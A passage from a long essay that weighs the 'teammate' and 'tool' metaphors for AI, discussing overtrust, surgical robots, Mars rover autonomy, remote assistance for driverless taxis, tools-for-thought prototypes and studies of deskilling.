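The charge of misplaced responsibility therefore works better as a demand on organisations than as an objection to the word "teammate". Someone has to answer for each thing a machine does, and that person needs enough information and authority to prevent harm. A company that calls its software a teammate may forget to name that person. At Three Mile Island, there were people who could be held responsible, but they lacked the information they needed.

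### Overtrust and disappointment

The overtrust charge is that presenting a machine as a teammate may lead people to trust it as they would a human teammate, because people respond socially to machines that behave like people. If the machine lacks the abilities that make such trust reasonable between people, its users will rely on it more than they should.

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford showed in numerous studies that people respond socially to computers, and McCarthy cites work by Reeves and Nass in which people were polite even to very basic interfaces. But Nass doubted that machines could live up to such treatment. He and Victoria Groom wrote in 2007 that "robots fail as teammates". They found that robots lacked mental models and self-awareness, both of which matter for trust. A colleague who understands the job well can notice that the plan no longer fits the situation,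 and one who knows her own limits can ask for help before she does any damage.

Shneiderman also draws on Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns of three problems with human-like robots. First, people become emotionally attached to a robot and misuse it as a result. A bomb-disposal crew might hesitate to send a robot they have grown fond of towards a bomb. Second, people may expect a robot to take responsibility. A nurse might assume that the robot in a patient's room will raise the alarm if he falls, as a human colleague would. Third, people may misunderstand what the robot is for. Parents might leave a toddler with a home robot because it speaks kindly, although its makers designed it to play music and answer questions.

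The nurse and the parents trust their robots too much, while the bomb-disposal crew uses its robot too little for the one job that justifies having it. Robert's warnings also concern robots that look or act like people, which a robot can do without anyone calling it a teammate. His warnings therefore support Shneiderman's case against human-like design better than Shneiderman's case against the word "teammate".

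Groom and Nass's prediction also counts against the overtrust charge. They wrote that calling robots teammates encourages people to treat them as human teammates, and that "when expectations go unmet, a negative response is unavoidable". If they are right, disappointment would lead people to rely on the machine less. Hoffa reports a similar worry from Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist at Purdue University, who thinks the term could backfire if workers resist it or feel their employer is devaluing them.

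Overtrust and disappointment can both occur. A new user may trust the machine too much until its first bad mistake and too little afterwards, or some users may start out credulous and others hostile. In either case, the label "teammate" would make people worse at judging how much to rely on the machine. But a critic who predicts both outcomes can explain almost any result, so the charge needs to specify which users will overtrust which machines, and when.

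People can also overtrust AI without calling it a "teammate". In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, objects to the word "partner" because it treats AI as human. He prefers to call AI a powerful tool. But neither of his two examples of misplaced trust depends on the label. He says AI has had too much influence on court sentencing decisions, while some doctors have discounted its advice too heavily.

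Fluent language is another possible cause, and renaming a chatbot would not make its answers less fluent. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI that supports decisions and describes a "fluency trap", which often increases trust without improving the decisions. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that wrong AI predictions tend to make experts in many fields perform worse.

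Defenders of the word reply that machines will acquire the abilities Groom and Nass found missing. McCarthy sees no reason to think the deficiencies are fundamental, and some have arguably shrunk a good deal since 2007. A current AI agent can restate a plan, ask what an instruction meant and report that it is stuck. However, Etzioni warns that an AI's explanations may not reflect the process that produced its answer. A user who hears a sensible account of the plan may conclude that she and the machine understand it in the same way, and she cannot easily check. Better conversation could therefore increase overtrust for a time, even as the machine becomes more reliable.

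In his other reply, McCarthy accepts that people will treat machines as social beings with little or no prompting, and argues that designers would be wise to plan for it, whatever metaphor they prefer. They could make machines follow ordinary etiquette, for instance by choosing a good moment to interrupt someone with a reminder to take medication. He adds that the tendency to see human qualities in machines varies between people but is fairly stable in each person, so avoiding the word "teammate" will not remove it.

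Shneiderman calls this reasoning "Nass's fallacy". Many people are willing to respond socially to robots, but that does not make it a good idea to design social robots. Another design might have worked better, and Nass's studies did not look for one. Shneiderman is right that the inference fails, and McCarthy is also right that a designer has to deal with users as they are.

The disagreement is about whether good manners help people rely on a machine appropriately. McCarthy counts etiquette's influence on how far users trust a machine's recommendations as a benefit. But etiquette doesn't indicate whether a recommendation is correct. If politeness makes a patient more likely to comply, a polite reminder to take the wrong pill is more dangerous than a rude one. A well-timed interruption, however, may help her think about the advice. So designers have reason to keep the manners that help people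 pay attention, and to be suspicious of those that only make the machine more persuasive.

Overtrust is a real problem, but there is more reason to blame human-like behaviour and fluent answers than the word "teammate". Shneiderman's concession to users also suggests this, because he does not mind what they call their computers, even though it is mostly users who overtrust them. Only experiments that change the label but not the machine can isolate the word's effect. *What's in a Name?* (2026), one such study, observes that use of the term "teammate" has outpaced the evidence.

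### What the metaphor hides from designers

Shneiderman's third charge is that the word "teammate" leads designers to miss opportunities. Unlike people, computers have sophisticated algorithms, huge databases, sensors better than human senses, displays that can show a great deal at once, and powerful "effectors", the parts of a machine that act on the world. Designers who take a human teammate as their model will tend to copy what people do and overlook what only a computer can do, which will make the product worse.

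Shneiderman gives the example of a team that designed a rescue robot to interpret its own video and send its operators text messages describing what it was "seeing". A person on the scene with a radio would have to describe it in words, but a robot with a camera can send the picture, which holds far more detail and takes less time to understand. He contrasts the text messages with three-dimensional heart scans that use false colour to show the volume of blood flow, a view no human colleague could give a cardiologist by talking to her.

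The example is persuasive for an operator with one robot, but less so for an operator with twenty, who cannot watch every feed and might welcome a message that one robot has found somebody's hand under a beam. The best design would probably send the message with the picture attached. That would combine a habit of good teammates with a capability of computers, which Shneiderman allows for when he recommends building "mature and proven" features of teammate designs into devices that people control.

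Critics of the tool camp, as McCarthy reports, think the charge confuses two ideas. A "teammate of humans" is anything that cooperates with people on a task in which each depends on the other. A "human teammate" is a person, or a machine as capable as one. Shneiderman's argument applies to designers who are trying to build a human teammate, and many teaming researchers say they are not. Those who take working animals as their model share his objection, calling full imitation of people somewhat misguided because it ignores the skills that only a robot can bring. A handler, for example, works with a dog because it has a better sense of smell than she does.

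But some teaming researchers do model AI on people. Xu and Gao want human-AI teams to use the unique abilities of both sides, a goal that resembles Shneiderman's. Yet they base the AI's design on Mica Endsley's psychological model of how people perceive a situation, understand it and predict what will happen next, and they give the AI an information-processing architecture that mimics the human one. They also encourage designers to mimic mature human teamwork. This may turn out well, since an AI that organises its information as people do could be easier for them to follow. But Shneiderman warned against this kind of imitation, and Xu and Gao's article sets out to answer him.

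The tool metaphor can hide design choices too. McCarthy reports a complaint that its supporters rely on examples such as digital cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots, which are too simple to represent the complex mental work that teaming researchers have in mind. An AI agent may work for hours on a task whose goal turns out to be ambiguous. Its designers must decide when it should stop and ask, whom to ask, and what to do while it waits. The example of a camera is little help with these decisions.

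Questions like these come easily to someone thinking about teams. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues listed ten challenges in making a machine work as well as a human teammate. For example, the machine would have to be predictable, controllable and able to negotiate with people about goals. Shneiderman cites the list as a warning, and Klein and his colleagues did offer it partly as "cautionary tales" about technology that disrupts coordination, but they also meant it to stimulate research. Shneiderman wants his supertools to be predictable and controllable too, so both metaphors lead to these two requirements. Negotiation about goals is harder to derive from the idea of a tool.

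Klein has since returned to the question with Naikar, Hoffman and three others in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making. Other researchers want to drop the choice between tool and teammate. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* argues that the dispute hides things designers need to know, and proposes the "sidekick" of popular fiction, who does some of the work and helps the hero do the rest. The paper applies the idea to projects in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and reports that it led to design ideas that earlier approaches would have missed.

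If a third metaphor produces new ideas, that is good evidence that metaphors affect what designers notice, but not that any one metaphor is best, since a new comparison will usually suggest something. Shneiderman's charge holds against designers who treat "teammate" as an instruction to imitate a person. It would hold against designers who use the word to ask how the machine should coordinate with people only if he showed that they build worse products, and one rescue robot is not enough evidence of that.

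### The people behind the machine

Advait Sarkar, a computer scientist at Cambridge and University College London, prefers "tool" for a different reason. Sarkar (2023) argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that talk of collaborating with AI hides the people whose work went into it. Collaborating means labouring together, so he asks whose labour the machine contributes.

With ordinary software, he says, the answer is fairly clear. Adobe pays and credits the programmers who write Photoshop, and an artist who uses it to make a picture is paid and credited for the picture. AI systems depend on a third group, the people who label training data. They mark the faces in photographs, the defects in products or the abuse in social media posts, and the system learns from their judgements. A user who credits the AI as a collaborator is crediting the software with skills that came from these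 people.

Many of them work in poor conditions. Sarkar cites a Time magazine investigation that found that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling harmful text to build ChatGPT's safety filters, and that many of them had lasting mental health problems afterwards. TikTok moderators had to review up to 1,000 videos a day, which meant watching them at triple speed. In India, labelling jobs often require a university degree but seldom lead to the engineering careers that recruits hope for.

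He compares this with the automat, a kind of American restaurant where customers bought hot meals from a wall of coin-operated compartments. It looked automated, but cooks and dishwashers worked behind the wall. Because AI stores and replays human judgements, the workers behind it can be much further removed from customers than those in the automat were.

Sarkar's facts about labelling are a strong reason to care how AI companies treat these workers, but a weaker reason to call AI a tool. His account of credit for tools covers only the toolmaker and the user, and he brings in the labellers because they do not fit it. Someone who picks up a hammer does not usually think about the miners who dug the iron ore. Calling AI a tool would stop people from giving the machine credit for work, but the credit could easily go to the company that sells it.

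His other argument, as McCarthy quotes it, is that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration", and that an AI should count as a collaborator only if it behaves like a human one "in all important respects". Search-and-rescue dogs would fail that test, although their handlers plainly work with them. An AI agent that asks questions and suggests another approach is also quite different from a hammer, even if it is not a colleague.

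The charge of misplaced responsibility concerns people who should take the blame but are overlooked when a machine is called a teammate, such as the managers and designers in Elish's accidents. The labour argument adds overlooked people who are owed credit or better pay. Calling the machine a tool at least leads people to ask who made it. But a public record of who labelled the data, and on what terms, would help the labellers more than either word.

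## Teleoperated robots and control rooms as models

Shneiderman's alternatives to teammates and autonomous machines include the remotely operated tele-bot and the control room. Working examples of both exist, but they give people very different degrees of control. A surgeon using a da Vinci robot guides every cut, while most of the remote staff who help driverless taxis can only offer advice.

### Surgery from a console

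A surgeon using a da Vinci sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient. She looks into a viewer that shows a magnified, three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, and holds a controller in each hand. As she moves the controllers, robotic arms at the operating table make matching movements with small instruments, which enter the body through cuts about a centimetre long.

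A surgical robot changes the surgeon's movements in two ways. Motion scaling shrinks them. At a setting of 3 to 1, she moves her hand three centimetres to move the instrument one. The tremor filter removes the hand's natural shaking, which occurs roughly ten times a second, and passes on the slower movements she intends. With the same scaling, a tremor of 0.3 millimetres becomes 0.1 millimetres at the instrument, and the filter removes most of what is left. She can also press a pedal to disconnect the controllers while she moves her hands back to a comfortable position, much as people lift a computer mouse that has reached the edge of the desk. The instruments stop if she takes her head out of the viewer.

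The surgeon decides everything else, including where to cut, how hard to pull and when to switch to open surgery. "Robots don't perform surgery," says the robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical, in a statement quoted by SF Magazine.

The da Vinci is clearly a tool, but it is a weaker example of high automation because it makes the surgeon's control finer while carrying out hardly any of the operation by itself. Working through the console also deprived surgeons of almost all sense of touch. Until Intuitive added force feedback to the da Vinci 5 in 2024, they had to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch.

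Researchers have since used similar hardware to automate much more of an operation. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a robot carry out part of a gallbladder removal by itself, on pig gallbladders outside the body. According to New Atlas, they built it on a da Vinci research kit. The robot had to clip and then cut the duct and artery that connect to the gallbladder, which took 17 steps by the count in Danford (2025), *Robot performs autonomous cholecystectomy using video training, voice feedback*.

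Two learned programs divided the work. A planner examined the camera images and chose an instruction in ordinary English, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second program turned the instruction into arm movements. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 training demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some, a person deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed how to recover. These demonstrations seem to have helped. In one of the project's videos, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to one.

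The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had been trained on. That is impressive, but the sample is small, and a robot that failed three times in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The gallbladders were also on a bench, where they did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. Danford reports that the robot was slower than a human surgeon. Kim and colleagues describe it as "operating fully autonomously", whereas the newsletter article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "routine help from humans". Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* says the robot coped when the researchers changed its starting position and used dyes to alter the look of the tissue, but calls the work a proof of concept.

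In these experiments, a person could watch the robot and correct it by voice but did not guide its movements. So the same kind of arm can be a tele-bot in one operating room and largely autonomous in another, depending on how its designers divide control.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots that follow the suture, managing the loose thread while the surgeon sews. The surgeon uses her own hands and does not steer the robot, so it is hard to describe the robot as an extension of her. It does a job that normally belongs to a human assistant, a junior member of the team, though she remains in charge of the operation.

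### Driving on Mars

A surgeon at a console sees the effect of each movement almost immediately, but the radio delay makes it impossible to drive a Mars rover that way. Mars is 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's rovers. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports a delay of about 20 minutes in December 2025, when the planets were further apart.

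Suppose a driver steered Perseverance, NASA's newest Mars rover, with a joystick when signals took 20 minutes to travel each way. If she saw a rock in its path, her picture would be 20 minutes old, and her command to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. The rover covers about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, and at that speed it would travel 62 metres in those 40 minutes. She could instead move it a short way and wait for a new picture, but then she could make only about six moves in four and a half hours. Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in slightly less time than that on 19 June 2025, a one-day record (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025).

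The team therefore gives the rover a plan for a day or more at a time. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, describe the cycle for Curiosity, an older rover:

1. The team checks the rover's condition and how well it carried out the previous plan.
2. Scientists and engineers choose the next activities, starting from an outline that colleagues have prepared for the week.
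3. They turn the activities into commands, check them, and send them up in the Martian morning.
4. The rover carries out the commands and sends back data through orbiting spacecraft, usually in three to five sessions a day.

The cycle often slips because a day on Mars is about 40 minutes longer than one on Earth. On some days, pictures from the end of a drive arrive too late for the next plan. The team then limits what the rover may do until people have seen the pictures, since it might otherwise drive away from a rock the scientists wanted to examine.

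Once a drive begins, the rover navigates without human help. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) explains that the rover's software looks up to 15 metres ahead, compares the height of the ground under each wheel, and chooses a path around obstacles. The planners can mark areas that the rover must stay inside or keep out of.

The rover's operators also decide how cautious it should be. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software originally refused slopes steeper than 16 degrees. For two months in 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover could not steer itself. The engineers ran simulations and raised the limit. Later that year, the rover stopped on two drives because the ground was too featureless for it to measure its progress from pictures. For the next drive, the planners switched off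 the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels for 20 metres. This is a good example of the kind of override Shneiderman wants, because the people using it understood the machine and had time to think.

Perseverance probably steers itself for less of its distance than the usual figure of over 90% suggests. Maimone and colleagues give that figure in their text, but their breakdown of the distance driven up to December 2025 shows that the rover chose its own way around obstacles for 75% of it and followed a path sent from Earth for another 23%. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) says more carefully that the rover used its navigation system "to assess the terrain ahead" for more than 90% of the distance.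 The higher figure may therefore include stretches where the rover mapped the ground without acting on the map.

Even 75% self-driving is far more than Spirit and Opportunity managed. Those rovers, which landed in 2004, used their navigation systems for about 5% of their driving. In October 2026, after five and a half years on Mars, Perseverance passed the distance record of 45.16 kilometres that Opportunity had set over almost 15 years. Leaving more of the steering to the rover lets the scientists reach more of the rocks they want to study. This supports Shneiderman's claim that people can gain influence over the result while giving up many small decisions.

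For Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL also automated some of the planning. Planners normally sketch a route as waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. For these two drives, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote the waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

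NASA's release slightly overstates the AI's independence when it says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". By Anthropic's account, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving, then reviewed its plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely. The release doesn't mention this, and says that the AI used the same imagery as human planners. Anthropic has an interest in the story, but this detail makes its model look less independent, so there is little reason to doubt that part of its account.

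In December, one machine proposed the route and another steered along it, while people chose the goal, checked the route and decided whether to send it. People still have a lot of control under this arrangement if they check thoroughly. JPL's engineers expect the method to halve their route-planning time. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotics team between September 2024 and December 2025, shrinking it by more than half, and that budget cuts allowed JPL to replace only 40% of them. A smaller team would gain more from automated planning but have fewer people to notice a bad plan.

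People also study the rover's own choices after a drive. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows an animation that lets planners see why the rover took one path over another. People also used to work out its exact position for it. In *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* (2026), Vandi Verma of JPL compares the rover's situation to being alone in a desert with "one phone call a day" to ask where you are. Since February 2026, the rover has been able to find its position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit.

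### Hospitals and driverless taxis

Unlike a rover, which has a whole team to itself, a control room lets a few people direct many processes at once. Several large hospitals have one, usually called a command centre. The staff watch screens that show free beds, patients waiting in the emergency department, operating rooms in use and ambulances on their way. Software forecasts where beds will run short. The staff can assign a bed, accept a patient from another hospital, send a porter or ask a ward to speed up a discharge, but the patient's doctor decides whether she is well enough to go home.

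These centres are quite different from the control room in Shneiderman's pain relief example, where clinicians would supervise hundreds of dispensers. A command centre mostly directs people, who can object to a bad order. If the screen shows a bed as free while a patient is still in it, a nurse will point out the mistake, but a dispenser with a faulty sensor may give the wrong dose. The command centres are good evidence that one room can coordinate a complicated place, but weaker evidence that it can keep automated machines under control.

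Remote assistance for driverless cars is a closer match. When a car comes across something unusual, such as a lane blocked by roadworks, its software can send a request to a remote agent. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and can tell the car which lane to use or suggest a path, but the car steers and brakes itself.

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, says its remote agents advise the cars rather than control them (*Advice, not control*, 2026). In The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company says that agents do not "directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a US-based response team for crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car. Interaksyon's version of the same report (2026) adds that the cars can reject suggestions, and that Waymo says its staff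 have never moved a taxi remotely on US roads.

One reason to prefer advice to remote steering is signal delay, the same problem as on Mars but on a smaller scale. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels almost seven metres in half a second, so an agent steering it over a connection with a half-second delay would see it almost seven metres behind its true position. Her own reaction time would add to the gap. She can more safely tell a stationary car which side of a fire engine to pass.

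Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven autonomous vehicle companies in February 2026 about their remote staff, some of whom work overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports his concern that this could threaten safety, national security and privacy. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that the delay between car and agent varied between companies, apparently because each decided for itself how much delay was safe. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's office says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

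Whether a car will follow bad advice matters for the agent as well as for the passengers. If it will, the agent has more power than the word "advice" suggests, and she needs a clear enough picture of the situation to use it well. If the car reliably ignores bad advice, she has little control over what it does, and blaming her for a crash would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone.

### How many machines one person can direct

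Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple measure of how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

Fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making useful progress on one round of instructions. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation and give those instructions.

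Waymo's figures allow a rough example. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, and its cars drove over four million miles a week. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours of driving a week, or about 1,190 cars on the road at a typical moment. Each agent then has about 17 cars. Suppose an agent needs one minute to deal with a request. For a fan-out of 17, each car has to drive for at least 17 minutes between requests:

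17 minutes ÷ 1 minute = 17 cars

If the cars asked for help every five minutes instead, the fan-out would be 5, and Waymo would need about 240 agents. The speed and the one-minute length of each request are guesses, so the result is a rough estimate of how often Waymo's cars ask for help.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that requests never overlap. In practice, two cars will sometimes need help at the same time, and one will have to wait, perhaps in the middle of a junction. A power cut that put out a city's traffic lights could prompt hundreds of requests within minutes. An operator also needs time to understand each new scene, and may make more mistakes if she hurries. So a control room needs spare staff, and its managers should plan for the worst hour of the year as well as the average one. The same arithmetic applies to a person supervising many software agents.

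A da Vinci has a fan-out of one, because its instruments make progress only while the surgeon is guiding them. A Mars rover's fan-out is well below one. Perseverance can work for a day on one set of commands, but its robotics team has had as many as 60 engineers, and preparing each plan takes many hours of their combined time. The rover steers itself for most of its journey, yet it gets far more human attention than a taxi does. This fits Shneiderman's view that automation and human control are separate quantities. It also suggests that this much control is expensive, and that while NASA will pay for it for one irreplaceable rover, a taxi company could not afford it for 3,000 cars.

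### Tool use or supervised autonomy

Shneiderman's critics could reasonably object that a rover is a strange example of a tool, since it steers itself for three-quarters of its journey. A driverless taxi is an even stranger example. Perhaps both are better examples of supervised autonomy, in which a machine makes most of the decisions and people monitor it.

The three examples differ in what they would do if the person in charge fell asleep. The da Vinci's instruments would stop moving. Perseverance would finish the day's plan and wait for another. A Waymo car would keep collecting passengers until it met a situation it could not handle. Only the da Vinci behaves like an ordinary hand tool in this respect, and it is also the least automated of the three.

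Shneiderman has a good reply in the case of the rover, since his supertools can be highly automated as long as a person directs them. JPL's planners choose where Perseverance goes, mark the ground it must avoid, set its limits and review what it did. They can do this well partly because the rover can usually stop and wait until the next day if it meets a situation it can't resolve. Even with this oversight, a rover can get stuck, as Spirit did when it drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

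But this reply makes the word "tool" much broader. Sheridan calls such an arrangement supervisory control, and human-autonomy teaming researchers could describe the same rover as a partner that depends on the planners and they on it. Both camps want people to choose the goals and the machine to handle the rocks, so in this case they disagree mainly about what to call the arrangement.

The driverless taxi fits Shneiderman's definition less well, at least if the remote agent is the person meant to direct it. She doesn't choose where it goes, and it may reject her suggestions. Shneiderman's interlocks also override people, so rejection alone would not disqualify the taxi, but an interlock follows a fixed rule that its user can learn. The taxi's software checks her advice against its own assessment of the street, and she may not be able to predict whether it will follow that advice.

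The people with real control over the taxi work elsewhere in the company. They write and test the software, choose the streets and weather it may drive in, and can withdraw the whole fleet if something goes wrong. If the taxi is a tool, it is the company's, and the company should answer for what the taxi does.

The car also normally has to recognise when it needs help. If its software mistakes a flooded road for a wet one, it may drive in without requesting help, and the agent has no chance to prevent it. Groom and Nass found this self-awareness missing in robot teammates, and a control room with 17 cars to each agent depends on it just as much.

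## Prosthetics and tools for thought

A tele-bot lets a person act where her hands cannot reach. Other researchers who want machines to amplify people imagine a device that improves what a person can already do, as glasses improve sight. With such a device, it is more important to know how her own ability changes after she has used it for a while, a question Shneiderman left open in 2020.

### Glasses for the mind

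*Cognitive Orthoses* (2015), by Kenneth Ford, Patrick Hayes, Clark Glymour and James Allen of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, applies the comparison with glasses to AI. It distinguishes an orthosis, such as glasses, which corrects or amplifies an ability a person has, from a prosthesis, such as a wooden leg, which replaces one she lacks. Writing and the abacus were early cognitive orthoses.

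Ford and colleagues use the comparison to argue against imitating people. Would-be aviators spent years imitating birds' feathers and flapping, while the Wright brothers watched birds closely to learn about lift, thrust and stability. AI researchers, they argue, made the same mistake as the would-be aviators when they adopted the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell it from a person. Glasses help people see, but they "would never pass a Turing test for being an eye". Shneiderman accepts reproducing human abilities as a worthwhile goal for science. Ford and colleagues reject that goal even for science, because they think science should explain mental ability in general, not only the human kind.

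Ford and colleagues also say that fit affects the performance of such a device more than any other characteristic does. Some devices have what they call species fit, meaning that they fit almost everyone because they suit a trait people share. Others need to fit the individual. Ageing is one of their main examples, since it can affect memory, verbal skill and abstract reasoning. A woman whose memory is failing but whose reasoning is sound probably wants a program that reminds her of the facts and leaves the decision to her. The same program would be little use to a neighbour who has a good memory but can no longer follow a pension statement.

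The idea of an orthosis is compatible with calling computers teammates. Ford and colleagues end their article by saying that computers have already become our "amplifiers and teammates".

Comparing AI to glasses makes AI look better than it is in two ways. First, someone wearing glasses still does the seeing, whereas someone using a calculator for division reads symbols and presses keys while the machine divides. She gets more answers right without becoming better at division. Second, someone wearing the wrong lenses notices at once because the world is blurred, but a wrong answer from an AI system can look just like a right one.

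Some aids to thinking strengthen the thinker, unlike glasses, which aren't expected to strengthen the eyes. *Cognitive Artifacts*, from the Psychology of Technology Institute, describes a distinction that the mathematical biologist David Krakauer draws between aids that have this effect and aids that don't. People can absorb maps and Arabic numerals into their own thinking, so they keep some of the benefit when the map or the paper is gone. Satellite navigation and calculators, which he calls "competitive" artifacts, don't strengthen their users in this way.

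### A writing tool without a chat box

Advait Sarkar, who objects to the phrase "human-AI collaboration", is on a Microsoft Research team that builds what it calls tools for thought. *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, by Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, compares these tools both to a microscope and to learning algebra. A student who has learned algebra can use it anywhere, whereas a microscope improves a biologist's vision only while she is looking through it.

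*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025) demonstrates one of the team's prototypes with an invented user, Clara, who works for a drinks company and has to write a proposal on sustainable packaging.

1. Clara loads the transcript of a meeting, an internal report and a new industry report. The tool summarises the industry report section by section, and she chooses a "lens" that brings out what it says about consumers.
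2. She picks the sections that deserve a full reading, highlights passages and makes notes. Beside the text she sees "provocations", short critiques and comments that the AI has written. One raises a possible business opportunity, which she marks.
3. She builds an outline of her argument by hand, with links back to the documents.
4. The tool turns the outline into a draft. If she adds a heading to the outline, it generates a paragraph to go under it.
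5. She revises the draft. She can drag a paragraph to make it longer or shorter, or compare a practical version with an inspirational one. She writes some passages herself, and as she does so the tool offers counterarguments and points out fallacies instead of completing her sentences.

The prototype has no chat box. Clara can ignore a provocation, and Sarkar counts this as a success if she understands her work well enough to reject the criticism confidently.

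However, the tool writes most of Clara's sentences, so she gets much less practice in composing prose than in choosing what to read and deciding what to argue. That may be sensible for a manager at a drinks company, but a trainee journalist would probably want the reverse.

Another of the team's prototypes, ExtendAI, gives an investor no feedback until she has written down what she intends to buy or sell and why. It then returns her text with its comments in bold. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared it with RecommendAI, which simply suggests funds. In their study, 21 people used both tools to choose among 31 funds for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. ExtendAI fitted better with people's own reasoning and led to slightly better portfolios. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas for less effort, and participants were evenly split on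 which tool they preferred. Microsoft Research's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025) adds that ExtendAI's comments often echoed what users had written, which could reinforce their biases.

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested provocations on 24 people who were drawing up shortlists with AI. The AI suggested factors for ranking the candidates, and some participants also saw a provocation beside each factor, a warning of one or two sentences about its limitations or biases. The warnings prompted critical thinking. Sarkar claims in his talk that such tools can also reverse the loss of creativity that comes with AI, but according to his own footnote, the rise in the variety of people's shortlists with provocations was not statistically significant.

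Both experiments are small and cover only what people did while they had the tool. They are evidence that a designer can get people to think harder about a task. To find out whether people become better thinkers, researchers would have to test them afterward without the tool.

### What knowledge workers report

The team's worry about ordinary AI assistants is based partly on a survey of 319 knowledge workers, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). The workers gave 936 real examples of using generative AI at work. For each one, they reported whether they had thought critically, and whether six kinds of mental activity, such as analysis and evaluation, had taken more or less effort than they would have without AI.

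People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. People also spent less effort gathering information and producing text, and more checking the output and fitting it to their needs. According to Microsoft Research's summary, people put more effort into critical thinking with AI than without it when a task was important and had to be accurate, and less when it was routine and they were short of time.

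These answers describe how much effort people remember making, which is different from how skilled they are. Someone who reports less effort may be getting worse at her job, or may be sensibly saving her attention for a harder task. The survey also cannot establish causation. Confidence in the AI may make people careless, or people may give the AI tasks that need little thought and trust it on those.

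Lee and colleagues also worry that skills will fade in the long run. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that routine cases give people practice for the exceptions a machine leaves to them.

### Doctors who had become used to AI

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the gradual loss, through disuse, of a skill someone once had. To detect it, researchers need to measure how well people perform without AI before and after they have worked with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues did this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025).

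In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software's introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

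Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. A drop that large would seldom happen by chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling in any other study.

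There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects some of them. The patients differed between the two periods, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. The paper by Budzyń and colleagues contains others:

- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried.
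- Most of the fall came from a few doctors. The rate for the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.
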